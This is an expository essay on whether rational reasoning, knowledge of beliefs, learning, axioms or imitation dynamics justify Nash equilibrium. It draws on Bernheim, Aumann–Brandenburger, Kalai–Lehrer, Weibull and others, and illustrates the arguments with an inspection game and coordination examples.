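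Now suppose the third player thinks the other two will go up and left with probability 1/2 and down and right with probability 1/2. The match bet pays 0.7 for sure, while each simple bet pays 0.5 on average, so the match bet is a best reply. That makes either direction reasonable for each of the other two, and every strategy in the game survives.

Bernheim and Pearce both required a player's beliefs about different opponents to be independent. Bernheim thought correlation "nonsensical" in a game without communication, because the opponents' choices cannot affect each other. Brandenburger and Dekel think independence suits a laboratory, where the experimenter puts the players in separate rooms, but that players elsewhere may coordinate through signals that the model leaves out. Beliefs can also be correlated without any coordination. Suppose someone knows that two strangers learned to drive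 in the same country, but not whether it was Britain or France. Hearing that one of them keeps left would make it more likely that the other does too, although neither influences the other. A rational player can hold such a conjecture. Independence is therefore an extra assumption, and without it the theorem about common belief in rationality gives the larger set. The two sets are the same in two-player games, because each player has only one opponent.

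### A circle of reasons

In the game between the worker and the firm, elimination removes nothing, because the cycle of best replies supplies a reason for every strategy:

1. She would shirk if she expected the firm to trust her.
2. The firm would trust her if it expected her to work.
3. She would work if she expected the firm to inspect.
4. The firm would inspect if it expected her to shirk.

The fourth line leads back to the first, so a worker who shirks can justify her choice at every level of reasoning. She expects the firm to trust her because she thinks it expects her to work, and she thinks it expects that because it believes she expects an inspection, and so on around the circle. No step attributes an irrational choice to either of them. A firm that inspects can justify its choice in the same way, starting from the fourth line. If the worker starts from the first line and the firm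 starts from the fourth, the firm catches her and she gets 0. Her conjecture was wrong even though she was rational and knew the firm was rational. None of the four cells of the table is an equilibrium, so when both reason this way, at least one of them is always wrong.

Mixed strategies have the same problem, because a worker who expects the equilibrium rate of inspection still has no reason to shirk exactly 20% of the time. Yet this is a solvable game with exactly one equilibrium, and Nash's argument applies most directly to games of that kind.

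One might blame the mixed equilibrium, with its weak incentives. Bernheim has a game that answers this. After elimination has removed one strategy from each side, three remain for each player:

| | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | *b*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***a*₁** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| ***a*₂** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| ***a*₃** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The only equilibrium is the middle cell, where each player would lose by switching. But *a*₁ is the best reply to *b*₃, *b*₃ to *a*₃, *a*₃ to *b*₁, and *b*₁ to *a*₁. These best replies form a cycle through the four corners, like the worker's, and all six strategies are rationalizable. If the players try to outguess each other in the corners and each succeeds half the time, they average 3.5, compared with 3 in equilibrium. Rational players therefore need not deduce that the equilibrium will be played, even though it is unique and strict.

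### Missing each other

Rationalizability serves the lost couple even worse, because equilibrium is easy to recognize in their case. He goes to the second floor because he expects her there, and he expects her there because he thinks she expects him there, and so on without end. She goes to the third floor by the same reasoning. All four floors are rationalizable, and the couple fail to meet in 12 of the 16 combinations.

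Agreeing on which meeting place is best wouldn't be enough. Suppose that meeting on the second floor, next to the café, is worth 2 to each of them and meeting on the third is worth 1. (Osborne and Rubinstein use the same payoffs in a game about choosing between Mozart and Mahler.) She still does better by going to the third floor if she thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that he is there, and his being rational doesn't rule that out.

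Real couples often manage to coordinate. Bernheim recalls Thomas Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Native New Yorkers tend to go to Grand Central Station and tourists to the Empire State Building, and within each group people usually find each other. When a native has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habits, neither place stands out. A shared background helps people coordinate here, and that is a fact about their psychology. Coordination is harder with three players and two equilibria, since a player may expect one opponent to follow the first equilibrium and the other to follow the second, and the best reply to that combination may belong to neither equilibrium.

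### Two springs and three

Reasoning is most successful in the case of Cournot's proprietors. Assume that the price is 1 minus the total amount *Q* that all of them sell, and that the water costs them nothing. Osborne and Rubinstein apply this formula even where it makes the price negative. A proprietor who expects the others to sell *r* in total earns *q* × (1 − *q* − *r*) from selling *q*, and does best to sell (1 − *r*)/2, or nothing if *r* is above 1. If the proprietor is unsure how much the others will sell, the best amount depends only on the average of the conjectured totals, weighted by their probabilities.

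Suppose two proprietors can each sell anything from 0 to 1. Whatever each expects the other to sell, neither can justify selling more than 1/2, the monopoly output. If each knows this about the other, neither should sell less than (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4. If each knows that, neither should sell more than (1 − 1/4)/2 = 3/8. The table shows the outputs that remain after each round, with two proprietors and with three.

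| Round | Two proprietors | Three proprietors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 to 3/8 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 4 | 5/16 to 3/8 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 |

For two, the range halves every time and closes in on 1/3, the equilibrium. Here reasoning does everything that Nash's argument asks of it.

With three proprietors, the elimination stops after one round. Two rivals who each sell up to 1/2 may sell up to 1 between them, and the best reply to that is to sell nothing. If they sell nothing, the best reply is 1/2. Any amount *q* in between is the best reply to rivals who sell 1 − 2*q* in total. In equilibrium each sells 1/4 and the price is 1/4. But three rational proprietors, each expecting the other two to sell nothing, could all sell 1/2 and drive the price to −1/2. If each expected the other two to sell 1/2 each, all three would sell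 nothing. Bernheim found that every output from zero up to the monopolist's also survives with any larger number of firms.

Adding a proprietor changes how errors carry over from one step of reasoning to the next. A proprietor who overestimates the rivals' total sales by some amount sells too little by half that amount. With one rival, each further step of "he thinks that I think" halves the possible error. With two, the rivals' errors can add up to twice as much, so halving the total leaves the possible error unchanged.

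### Correct conjectures

In all of these failures, at least one player's conjecture does not match what the others do. Common knowledge of rationality ensures that each player makes a best reply to some conjecture, and that each conjecture attributes to the others only choices they could defend. It does not ensure that the conjectures are true, as equilibrium requires.

Osborne and Rubinstein prove that if every player is rational and knows what all the others will do, the players' choices form an equilibrium. They call this knowledge a very strong assumption and say it is not clear how players would get it in a simultaneous game played only once. Weaker conditions on what players know about one another's conjectures can also be enough for equilibrium. Bernheim concludes that rationality does not require equilibrium, and that equilibrium is a hypothesis about psychology that is plausible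 in some games and not in others.

Bernheim also rejects experience, the obvious source of true conjectures. He argues that repetition cannot guide players who do not notice it, and that players who do notice it are really playing one larger game, in which they again choose without knowing the others' plans. This objection has force against Cournot's two proprietors, who meet repeatedly, but much less against Nash's populations. Osborne and Rubinstein accept past play as a basis for expectations as long as no strategic link connects one play with the next, a condition that nearly holds for workers who meet a different firm every day. Bernheim himself says that dynamics are easy to generate once players are less than fully rational.

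### Where elimination reaches equilibrium

In some games, elimination leaves a single strategy for each player. That profile is then the game's only equilibrium, and predicting it doesn't require assuming that players' beliefs are correct. This happens with the two proprietors. It also happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one round of elimination is enough because each suspect does better to confess whatever the other does. Osborne and Rubinstein also cite a contest in which people guess whole numbers and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Only the lowest number survives elimination.

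Theorists call a game dominance solvable when elimination settles the outcome, but they differ on which kind of elimination they mean. The procedure described so far fails to eliminate some odd choices. Bernheim reports a game, suggested by Mark Machina, in which two players each name a positive whole number and the lower number wins. The only sensible choice is 1. Yet a player can justify naming 7 by being certain that the other will name 8, can explain that choice by supposing the other is certain of 9, and so on without end. Naming 7 is weakly dominated by naming 1, which never does worse and sometimes does better.

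Eliminating weakly dominated strategies too seems natural, and Osborne and Rubinstein's definition of dominance solvability does so, but the result can depend on the order of elimination. In the following game, Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Eliminating Top first makes Right the better choice for the column player, and the payoffs are (2, 1). Eliminating Bottom first makes Left the better choice, and the payoffs are (1, 1). To avoid this dependence on order, Osborne and Rubinstein's definition removes all weakly dominated strategies together in each round. The case for eliminating weakly dominated strategies is also weaker than the case for eliminating strictly dominated ones. As Bernheim says, a weakly dominated choice can be perfectly sensible for someone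 who is literally certain what the others will do, so the reason to doubt the choice is that such certainty is doubtful.

Bernheim proves that a single equilibrium remains in games where players take turns and see every earlier move, provided that no player is indifferent between any two ways the game could end and that all players expect rational choices in every part of the game that might still be reached. The last mover's choice is then clear, so the choice before it is clear too, and so on back to the first move. The second assumption is strong, since it has players go on expecting rational choices even after a move that no rational player would have made.

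Bernheim's most telling result concerns games in which players choose at the same time and their best replies vary smoothly with what they expect. He proves that, apart from exceptional borderline cases, elimination can narrow the choices to equilibrium strategies only when there is a single equilibrium and Cournot's step-by-step adjustment leads to it from every starting point. With two players, a slightly stronger form of this stability is also sufficient. So in these games, whenever reasoning alone leads two people to equilibrium, they would also reach it, and more easily, by repeatedly replying to each other's last move. The two proprietors need seven rounds of elimination, and so six layers of beliefs about each other's rationality, to narrow the range of outputs to less than 0.01. Bernheim shows that players who check enough layers come arbitrarily close to a rationalizable strategy,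 but he thinks people are unlikely to check that many.

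## What rational players must know about each other's beliefs

If all the players are rational and know what the others will do, their choices form an equilibrium. The worker and the firm cannot meet that condition, because no cell of their table is an equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, ask instead what players would have to know about each other's beliefs. Like Harsanyi, they treat a player's mixed strategy as the other players' conjecture about what that player will do, so the 20% in the mixed equilibrium is the probability the firm assigns to the worker having decided to shirk.

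### Two players

Aumann and Brandenburger prove that two players' conjectures about each other's actions form a Nash equilibrium if both players know both payoff functions, both know that both are rational, and each knows the other's conjecture. To know something here means to give it probability 1.

The example of the worker and the firm makes the proof easy to follow. Let *x* be the probability the firm assigns to the worker shirking, and *y* the probability the worker assigns to the firm inspecting. The firm knows *y*, and the worker knows *x*.

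1. Suppose *y* is below 0.4. The firm knows that she is rational and holds this conjecture, so it knows that she will shirk, and *x* is 1. She knows this, and she knows that the firm is rational, so she is sure of an inspection. Then *y* is 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose *y* is above 0.4. The firm is then sure that she will work, she is sure that it will trust her, and *y* is 0. This is a contradiction too.
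3. So *y* is exactly 0.4. If *x* were anything but 0.2, the firm would have a single best reply, she would know which one, and *y* would be 0 or 1. So *x* is 0.2.

The general proof is the same argument without the numbers. The firm can give positive probability only to the worker's best replies to her conjecture, because a rational worker with her payoffs would choose nothing else. The same holds for her conjecture about the firm. These two restrictions together are Nash's 1951 condition, with conjectures in place of probabilities of play.

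The players' beliefs form the equilibrium, and their actions can be any that those beliefs allow. Here the beliefs allow all four cells of the table, just as common knowledge of rationality did, so a firm can catch a worker shirking without contradicting the theorem. The conditions also don't guarantee that the 20% is accurate. A worker who shirks every day still meets them, provided that each firm she visits puts the chance that she shirks at 20% and she knows it.

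The theorem determines actions only where best replies are unique. In Bernheim's three-by-three game, common knowledge of rationality ruled out none of the six strategies, but the three conditions make each player certain that the other will choose the middle strategy. The middle is then the only best reply, so both choose it.

### A third player

In a two-player game, a player's conjecture about the opponent has the same form as a mixed strategy. In a three-player game, a conjecture assigns probabilities to pairs of opponents' actions, and these probabilities need not be the product of a separate mixed strategy for each opponent.

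Adding a lawyer to the inspection game shows the problem. She can wait at the firm's gate, which earns her 10 if the firm catches the worker shirking and nothing otherwise, or stay in her office and earn 1 for certain. Her choice does not affect the other two players. Suppose she believes that somebody always tips off the firm when the worker shirks. She assigns probability 0.2 to the worker shirking and being caught, 0.2 to the worker working and being inspected, and 0.6 to the worker working without being inspected. Her expected payoff from waiting at the gate is 2, so she waits.

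All three players now agree on every individual probability: 20% for shirking, 40% for inspection, and certainty that the lawyer is at the gate. Even if the payoffs, everyone's rationality and all the conjectures are common knowledge, these probabilities are not an equilibrium. If the worker and the firm randomized independently at those odds, the firm would catch a shirker only 8% of the time. The lawyer's expected payoff at the gate would then be 0.8, and she would do better in her office. Aumann and Brandenburger make the same point with a game of matching pennies and a third player who bets on the result. Their two-player conditions are also insufficient here for a simpler reason, which is that the worker and the firm might disagree about where the lawyer is, and then there is no single strategy to ascribe to her.

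Their theorem for three or more players therefore needs stronger assumptions. The players must have a common prior, so that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Payoffs and rationality must still be mutual knowledge, and the conjectures must now be common knowledge. A player's opponents then all hold the same conjecture about that player, and these shared conjectures form an equilibrium.

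The lawyer's case shows what the extra conditions do. The worker expects an inspection with probability 0.4 whether she is about to work or to shirk, and this is common knowledge. If all three players share a prior, her choice therefore carries no information about the firm's, and the lawyer cannot expect shirking and inspection to be correlated. A lawyer who expects this must have a different prior. A common prior does not guarantee equilibrium unless the conjectures are also common knowledge. For any finite number of levels, Aumann and Brandenburger construct a game with a common prior in which the players know one another's conjectures to that many levels, but the conjectures are not an equilibrium.

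One could also assume outright that the players agree and that each treats the others' actions as independent. Mutual knowledge is then enough for any number of players. Aumann and Brandenburger mention this option but find independence dubious as an assumption, though not necessarily as a conclusion.

Many theorists find the common prior dubious too. It makes sense for players who started with the same information and then learned different things, but it is much harder to justify for a worker and a firm who have never met. In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul cite their concerns about it as one reason they are dissatisfied with this kind of justification of Nash equilibrium. The assumption is still standard, as *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) acknowledges, though that paper does without it.

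### Common knowledge of rationality

Neither theorem lists common knowledge of rationality among its conditions. This surprised people, including Aumann, who had written in 1987 that the assumption of common knowledge "underlies all of game theory". He and Brandenburger say in 1995 that the remark no longer seems sound.

Players who know one another's actions need even less. For the couple lost in the department store, meeting on the second floor is worth 2 to each and meeting on the third is worth 1. In Aumann and Brandenburger's example with these payoffs, both are certain that the other will go to the third floor, and both go there, so they are in equilibrium. Yet she thinks there is an even chance that his choice is irrational. As far as she knows, he might believe that she is equally likely to be on either floor, in which case he should go to the second, where he would average 1 instead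 of 0.5.

Polak presents a qualification in *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality* (1997) and in an *Econometrica* article, *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium, and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1999). In games of complete information, where the payoffs are common knowledge, the Aumann–Brandenburger conditions do imply common knowledge of rationality. This is easiest to see when the conjectures are common knowledge too. Every action that anyone thinks possible is then a best reply to a conjecture that everybody knows. Everyone can check this, everyone knows that everyone can check it, and so on.

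So in the games that textbooks usually describe, the conditions for three or more players imply common knowledge of rationality. With two players and only mutual knowledge of the conjectures, rationality need not be common knowledge. The worker may know that the firm is rational and that it puts her chance of shirking at 20%, without knowing whether the firm thinks she is rational. In either case, the main assumption the theorems add to rationality is knowledge of the conjectures.

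### How would anyone know?

Knowing the exact probabilities in a stranger's mind seems harder than knowing what the stranger will do. Aumann and Brandenburger ask how a player could know them, and they answer with the example of someone buying a car. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and the buyer knows those statistics, so she knows his conjecture about her. Aumann and Brandenburger say they do not want to make too much of the example. It is awkward for anyone who hopes to justify equilibrium by reasoning alone, because the salesman's conjecture comes from a record of what many earlier customers did. Nash's participants accumulate exactly this kind of evidence in the mass-action argument.

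Agreeing beforehand works better in some games than in others. If the couple agree on the second floor before they separate, each knows where the other expects to meet, and neither has any reason to lie. The worker does have a reason to lie if she means to shirk, because she wants the firm to trust her. If she means to work, an inspection does her no harm, and she can truthfully promise to work. The firm would hear the same promise in either case, so it learns nothing from it.

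Where a convention exists, it is a good source of shared conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger note that an accepted convention about how to act, such as driving on the right, is an equilibrium if and only if it is common knowledge that everyone is acting rationally. But people know that others drive on the right because they have seen them do it, or have heard from people who have. A convention is a familiar pattern of past play, so it cannot help players in a game that has never been played.

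Players can coordinate on a focal point, such as Grand Central Station in Schelling's example, without any history of the same game, as long as each knows that the other shares their background. But focal points are of little use to the worker and the firm, because neither 20% nor 40% stands out until someone has done the algebra.

The remaining possibility is a shared theory. Suppose both have studied the same textbook, and each knows that the other has. They learn from it that the firm's conjecture is 20% and the worker's is 40%. This seems to me the strongest case for the rationalistic account, because these are the only conjectures the two could hold while knowing each other's. If the worker knew that the firm expected 10% shirking, she would know that it would trust her, and she would shirk. Her indifference was a problem when she had to choose her own odds, but it no longer is, because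 she can now do as she likes.

But the book can't show that a firm that keeps its conjecture private should expect 20%. That number follows from assuming that the conjecture is known, and a private conjecture of 10% is no less rational. If a game has several equilibria, the book must also specify which one to expect, and its readers must all accept that choice.

Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, argues that knowing that everyone is rational is in general inconsistent with knowing that everyone's beliefs are correct. Suppose two people want to meet, and she prefers the second floor while he prefers the third. She reasons that he will be right about her whatever she does, so she goes to the second floor and expects him there. He reasons the same way and goes to the third, so their beliefs cannot both be correct. The proof assumes that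 each player treats the other's belief as depending on her own choice. That is appropriate for a player who moves first in public, but not obviously for one who chooses unseen, and a player who takes the other's belief as fixed runs into no contradiction. Ismail's remark that nobody knows how players arrive at a common prior before play is harder to answer.

### Rational players who learn

Rational players could perhaps acquire correct conjectures by playing the same opponent repeatedly. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study an infinitely repeated game whose players know their own payoffs, assign initial probabilities to their opponents' strategies, and update these by Bayes' rule as they observe play. A strategy here is a complete plan for responding to any history of play. If the initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually used,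 the players eventually predict one another accurately, and their play approaches that of an equilibrium of the repeated game.

Suppose the worker thinks the firm is equally likely to inspect at random on 20%, 40% or 60% of days, and it actually inspects on 40%. If she sees 4 inspections in 10 days, her probability for the true rate rises from 33% to 56%. If she sees 40 in 100 days, it rises above 99.9%. Even if she had started with a far lower probability for the true rate, she would still become nearly certain of it with enough observations, as long as that probability wasn't zero.

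The firm, however, is learning too. Suppose it starts with the same sort of belief, that she shirks at random at some constant rate, and suppose each side finds out every evening what the other did. The firm's best plan is then to inspect on days when it thinks she is more than 20% likely to shirk, and to trust her on days when it thinks she is less likely to. This plan depends on her record rather than being random at a constant rate, and her best plan likewise depends on how often the firm has inspected. Each side's reasoning therefore leads it to a plan that the other gave zero probability before the first day.

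Broadening the players' beliefs does not generally solve this problem. Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) shows that in many repeated games, if players choose optimally given beliefs that are diverse in a sense he calls neutral, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. His *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) extends the result, showing that for a large class of games no beliefs can be learnable, consistent and suitably diverse all at once.

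Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, give the most pessimistic result. They describe very simple games in which rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to equilibrium. The example of the worker and the firm suggests roughly why. Unless the worker's estimate of tomorrow's chance of inspection makes her exactly indifferent, she has one best action. A firm that had learned to predict her would know that action and respond to it, and if she had learned to predict the firm, she would then want to do the opposite. Good prediction on both sides therefore requires both to be exactly indifferent, and neither knows what probability would make the other so.

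Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out in reply that players need to be able to learn only the opponent's optimal strategies, not every strategy the opponent might use. This weaker requirement makes rational learning of equilibrium possible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. So Bayesian reasoning may well be able to bring the lost couple together if they get lost every Saturday. The worker and the firm, whose interests conflict, are the harder case.

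Even where learning succeeds, it leads to an equilibrium of the repeated game, which may be very different from the one-shot equilibrium. If the worker and the firm are both patient, she might work nine days in ten and take the tenth off, while the firm trusts her throughout. If either breaks the pattern, both return to the 20% and 40% odds for good. Under this pattern she averages 6.4 and the firm 8, compared with 6 each in the one-shot equilibrium. Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that Kalai and Lehrer's condition does not ensure even approximate equilibrium when the repetition is long but finite.

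### Equilibrium from axioms

Another group of defenders leave the players' minds alone and ask what principles a theory of play should satisfy. Crescenzi (2025), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, imagines an impartial selector who picks a set of solutions for every game. Two of his four axioms are enough to exclude everything but equilibria. Removing strictly dominated strategies must not change the solutions, and a solution must remain one when other strategies are removed. (The other two axioms ensure that every equilibrium counts as a solution.)

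Suppose the selector picks the cell where the worker works and the firm trusts her. If the firm's option to inspect is removed, the second of these axioms requires that cell to remain a solution. But the worker now gets a sure 6 if she works and a sure 10 if she doesn't, so working is strictly dominated, and by the first axiom it cannot be part of any solution. The selector therefore cannot pick that cell and satisfy both axioms.

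The proof is valid, and it shows where the argument assumes correct beliefs. Once the firm cannot inspect, the worker knows that it will trust her. But in the original game she may be working because she fears an inspection, and she has no reason to care whether working would still be sensible without one. The axiom is reasonable for a selector whose choices all the players will learn, as in Nash's rational prediction.

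Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, use three different axioms for theories that offer at least one solution to every game. A player must give some probability to an action that is better than all her others whatever the other players do. Duplicate actions must make no difference. If a profile is a solution to each of two games, it must also be a solution when a coin toss decides between the games after the players have chosen. Only Nash equilibrium satisfies all three axioms, and theories that nearly satisfy them and also meet a symmetry condition yield only approximate equilibria.

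The coin-toss axiom does most to separate equilibrium from rationalizability. Take two games in which the row player gets these payoffs:

| | Game 1: Left | Game 1: Right | Game 2: Left | Game 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Bottom is rationalizable in the first game for a row player who expects Left, and in the second for one who expects Right. If a fair coin decides which game is played, Top gives an average of 2 and Bottom an average of 1 whatever the column player does. Bottom is rationalizable in both games only because the row player's expectation may differ between them. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that the failure arises because the players need not know the profile they are playing. Anyone who doubts that players know it therefore has a reason to doubt the axiom.

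In response, *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) considers theories that assign each player a set of plausible actions, in a game and in every smaller game made by removing actions. All of a player's plausible actions must be best replies to the same belief, whereas rationalizability allows a different belief for each action. Plausible actions must also remain plausible in the smaller games that result from removing implausible ones.

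In Bernheim's game, this rules out a set that contains both *a*₁ and *a*₃, because any belief that makes them equally good makes *a*₂ even better. It also rules out *a*₁ paired with *b*₃, because once we discard the row player's other strategies, the column player is certain to face *a*₁ and prefers *b*₁. Any theory that meets the two conditions must choose the middle cell. Brandl and Brandt prove that for almost all two-person zero-sum games, exactly one theory meets the conditions, and its plausible actions are those with positive probability in the equilibrium.

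This is progress, since each player's rationality now concerns only that player. But the players must still share one view of what is plausible, and the paper doesn't explain how strangers would come to share it. The result also doesn't specify probabilities, so both actions remain plausible for both the worker and the firm. In the couple's game with payoffs of 2 and 1, three different theories meet the conditions, and Brandl and Brandt leave the choice among equilibria to convention. In some games that aren't zero-sum, no theory meets the conditions.

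They also see no direct extension to three players because, as the lawyer example illustrates, beliefs about two opponents may be correlated, and different players may hold different beliefs about the same person. Their earlier axioms also depend on independence. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) points out that if the players' strategies may be correlated, several other concepts satisfy those axioms along with Nash equilibrium. One is correlated equilibrium, in which players follow a mediator's private advice and agree on how the mediator chooses it.

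## Imitation and trial in place of reasoning

The theorems about knowledge and the axioms for equilibrium don't explain how strangers come to share a view of how a game will be played. Nash's mass-action argument doesn't need a shared view, but it doesn't explain how people change strategies. In the 1990s game theorists began to fill this gap with models of players who don't reason about one another. Every so often these players look at another player's strategy, or consider an alternative, and switch if it seems to give a higher payoff.

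### From individual reviews to an equation

Weibull presented the basic model at the 1994 seminar that Kuhn and colleagues recorded. As in Nash's argument, each position in the game has a large population, and one member of each is drawn at random to play. Each person also reviews their strategy at occasional random moments, independently of everyone else. A revision rule describes when people do this and how they choose. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, identifies two assumptions behind such models, that people reconsider only occasionally and that when they do, they respond to current conditions without forecasting. Each makes the other more reasonable, since a strategy that does well today will probably do well next month if most people are slow to change.

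Under any rule, the number of people using a strategy changes by the number who switch to it minus the number who switch away. In the city of 10,000 workers and 10,000 firms, suppose 50% of workers shirk and 20% of firms inspect at the start, so that shirking pays 8 on average and working pays 6. Once a month, each worker picks a colleague at random and compares their average earnings. If the colleague earns more, she copies him with a probability of 1% for each point of difference. Of the 5,000 who work, about 2,500 pick a shirker, and 2% of those switch, so about 50 people turn to shirking and no one switches to working.

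The actual number will usually be between 35 and 65, which is a tiny difference among 10,000 people. In a city of 100 workers, the expected number would be half a person, and random variation would matter far more. For large populations, theorists therefore replace the random process with a differential equation that tracks the expected changes. Sandholm justifies this with a 1970 theorem by Thomas Kurtz, which shows that over any fixed period, the probability that the population stays within a given distance of the equation's solution approaches 1 as the population grows. Benaïm and Weibull (2003) proved that the probability of a larger departure shrinks exponentially with population size. The guarantee doesn't extend to unlimited time, because if every switch always has some chance of happening, a finite population will eventually visit every possible state.

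### Innovative adjustment

Weibull divides revision rules into two classes. In the first, which he calls innovative, people can adopt strategies that nobody is using. He requires that whenever any strategy, used or unused, would earn more than its population's average, at least one such strategy is gaining share. This is a weak requirement, because the strategy gaining share need not be the best one. If three strategies have payoffs of 9, 8 and 1 and the average is 5, the condition holds as long as either of the first two is gaining share.

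Under any innovative rule, every stationary state is a Nash equilibrium. If a state is not an equilibrium, some people in at least one population are using a strategy with a lower payoff than the best one available, so that population's average payoff is also below the best. At least one strategy therefore beats the average, and by Weibull's condition some such strategy is gaining share, so the state is not stationary.

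The condition doesn't guarantee the converse, that every equilibrium is stationary. No strategy beats the average in an equilibrium, so the condition doesn't restrict what people do there, and indifferent workers could drift away from the equilibrium shares.

Under one innovative rule, each strategy that would yield more than the average payoff attracts people at a rate equal to its lead over that average. These people come from all strategies in proportion to how many use each one. When all the workers shirk and all the firms trust them, the firms average −10 while inspecting would yield −2, so inspecting has a lead of 8 and firms begin to inspect even though none did before. Brown and von Neumann introduced the rule in 1950 for zero-sum games. According to Sandholm, Nash used a step-by-step version in his 1951 article to prove that equilibria exist, and theorists then forgot the rule for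 forty years.

Weibull also lets populations respond to remembered past payoffs as well as current ones. The result still holds if the remembered payoffs move toward the current ones, because the two are equal once everything is at rest, and the earlier argument applies.

He worries that innovative rules go somewhat beyond the spirit of the mass-action argument because they require some calculation. That is debatable, since Nash's own learning premise requires more of people than Weibull's condition does.

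### Imitation and the replicator equation

Weibull calls his second class imitative. People in it switch only between strategies already in use in their own population, and they judge these only by current performance. The change in a strategy's share is then the share multiplied by a growth rate, so a strategy that nobody uses stays unused.

The best-known example follows from the workers' way of copying colleagues. Write *x*ₐ for the share using strategy *a* and *p*ₐ for its average payoff. Someone who uses *b* comes across someone who uses *a* with probability *x*ₐ, and if *a* pays more, switches with a probability proportional to *p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ. With a suitable unit of time, the flow from *b* to *a* is *x*ᵦ × *x*ₐ × (*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ) if *a* pays more, and if *b* pays more, the same expression is negative and gives the flow in the other direction. Adding this up over all the strategies *b* gives

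change in *x*ₐ = *x*ₐ × (*p*ₐ − average payoff in the population),

because the shares add up to one. This is the replicator equation. A strategy's growth rate is simply its payoff minus the population's average.

At 50% shirking and 20% inspecting, the workers' average payoff is 7, so shirking grows at a rate of 8 − 7 = 1 and working shrinks at a rate of 1. The firms' average payoff is 0.6, so inspecting grows at a rate of 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 and trusting shrinks at a rate of 0.6. In the city these rates are percentages per month. Over one month the number of shirkers rises from 5,000 to 5,050, and if firms copy one another in the same way, the number of inspecting firms rises from 2,000 to 2,048.

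The biologists Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the equation in 1978 as a model of natural selection that would add an explicit process of change to Maynard Smith and Price's theory. According to Sandholm's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007), economists at first kept this interpretation and later realized that the same mathematics could describe people making decisions.

Several kinds of imitation lead to this equation. Björnerstedt and Weibull (1996), in *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation*, studied people who review their strategy more often the less they earn, and then copy whomever they meet. Suppose the monthly chance of a review is 1% for each point by which a person's earnings fall short of 10. Then 200 of those who work and 100 of the shirkers review. Half of each group meet someone who uses the other strategy, so 100 turn to shirking and 50 turn back, and shirking again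 has a net gain of 50. The net gain is also 50 if people ignore their own earnings and copy a colleague with a probability of 1% for each point the colleague earns.

Even a worker with nobody to copy can follow the replicator equation for a while. Weibull (1998), in *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?*, describes a result by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin about the same two players meeting repeatedly, each becoming likelier to repeat a choice the more it has just paid. Suppose the worker shirks with probability 0.5, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each day's experience has a weight of 1%. If she shirks and earns 0.8, her probability of shirking rises by 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.5, to 0.504. If she works and earns 0.6, it falls to 0.497. On average, this probability changes as the share of shirkers does in the replicator equation. The resemblance ends in the long run, when each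 player settles on one pure strategy. Even if all her strategies pay the same, the worker settles on one of them by luck, whereas the replicator equation leaves the shares in a population unchanged.

### When imitators are in equilibrium

If players only imitate one another, a stationary state need not be an equilibrium. Suppose all the workers shirk and all the firms trust them. The firms lose 10 a day and could cut the loss to 2 by inspecting, but the state persists because there is no inspecting firm to copy.

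The same happens in all four states where everyone in each population does the same thing. Sandholm's general rule for a broad family of imitative models is that a state is stationary exactly when it would be an equilibrium of the game restricted to the strategies in use. The stationary states of the inspection game are therefore the true equilibrium and the four uniform states.

Weibull's condition on imitation is nearly the same as his condition on innovation. If any strategy, used or not, would earn more than its population's average, then at least one such strategy must have a positive growth rate. For an unused strategy, this is the rate at which it would grow if a few people took it up. He shows that, under this condition, an imitating population is in equilibrium in any of three cases.

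1. *The state is stationary and every strategy is present.* Since all the shares are positive, they can stand still only if all the growth rates are zero. If the state were not an equilibrium, some strategy that beats the average would have a positive growth rate.

2. *The state is stable.* If it were not an equilibrium, some strategy that beats the average would have a positive growth rate there. If people already use that strategy, its share is growing and the state is not even stationary. If nobody does, let a few people adopt it. Growth rates vary continuously with the state, so the strategy keeps growing exponentially until the population has moved away.

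3. *A path that starts with every strategy present converges to the state.* Imitation never wipes out a strategy in finite time, so all the shares remain positive along the way. If the destination were not an equilibrium, some strategy that beats the average there would have a growth rate above some positive number once the path came close. It would then grow exponentially for ever, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1.

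The second case allows for missing strategies because the test of stability itself brings them in. The third comes closest to what Nash described. Weibull sums it up by saying that if behaviour settles down, people end up acting as if they all expected a particular equilibrium and played a best reply to it. (Whether it does settle down is another matter.)

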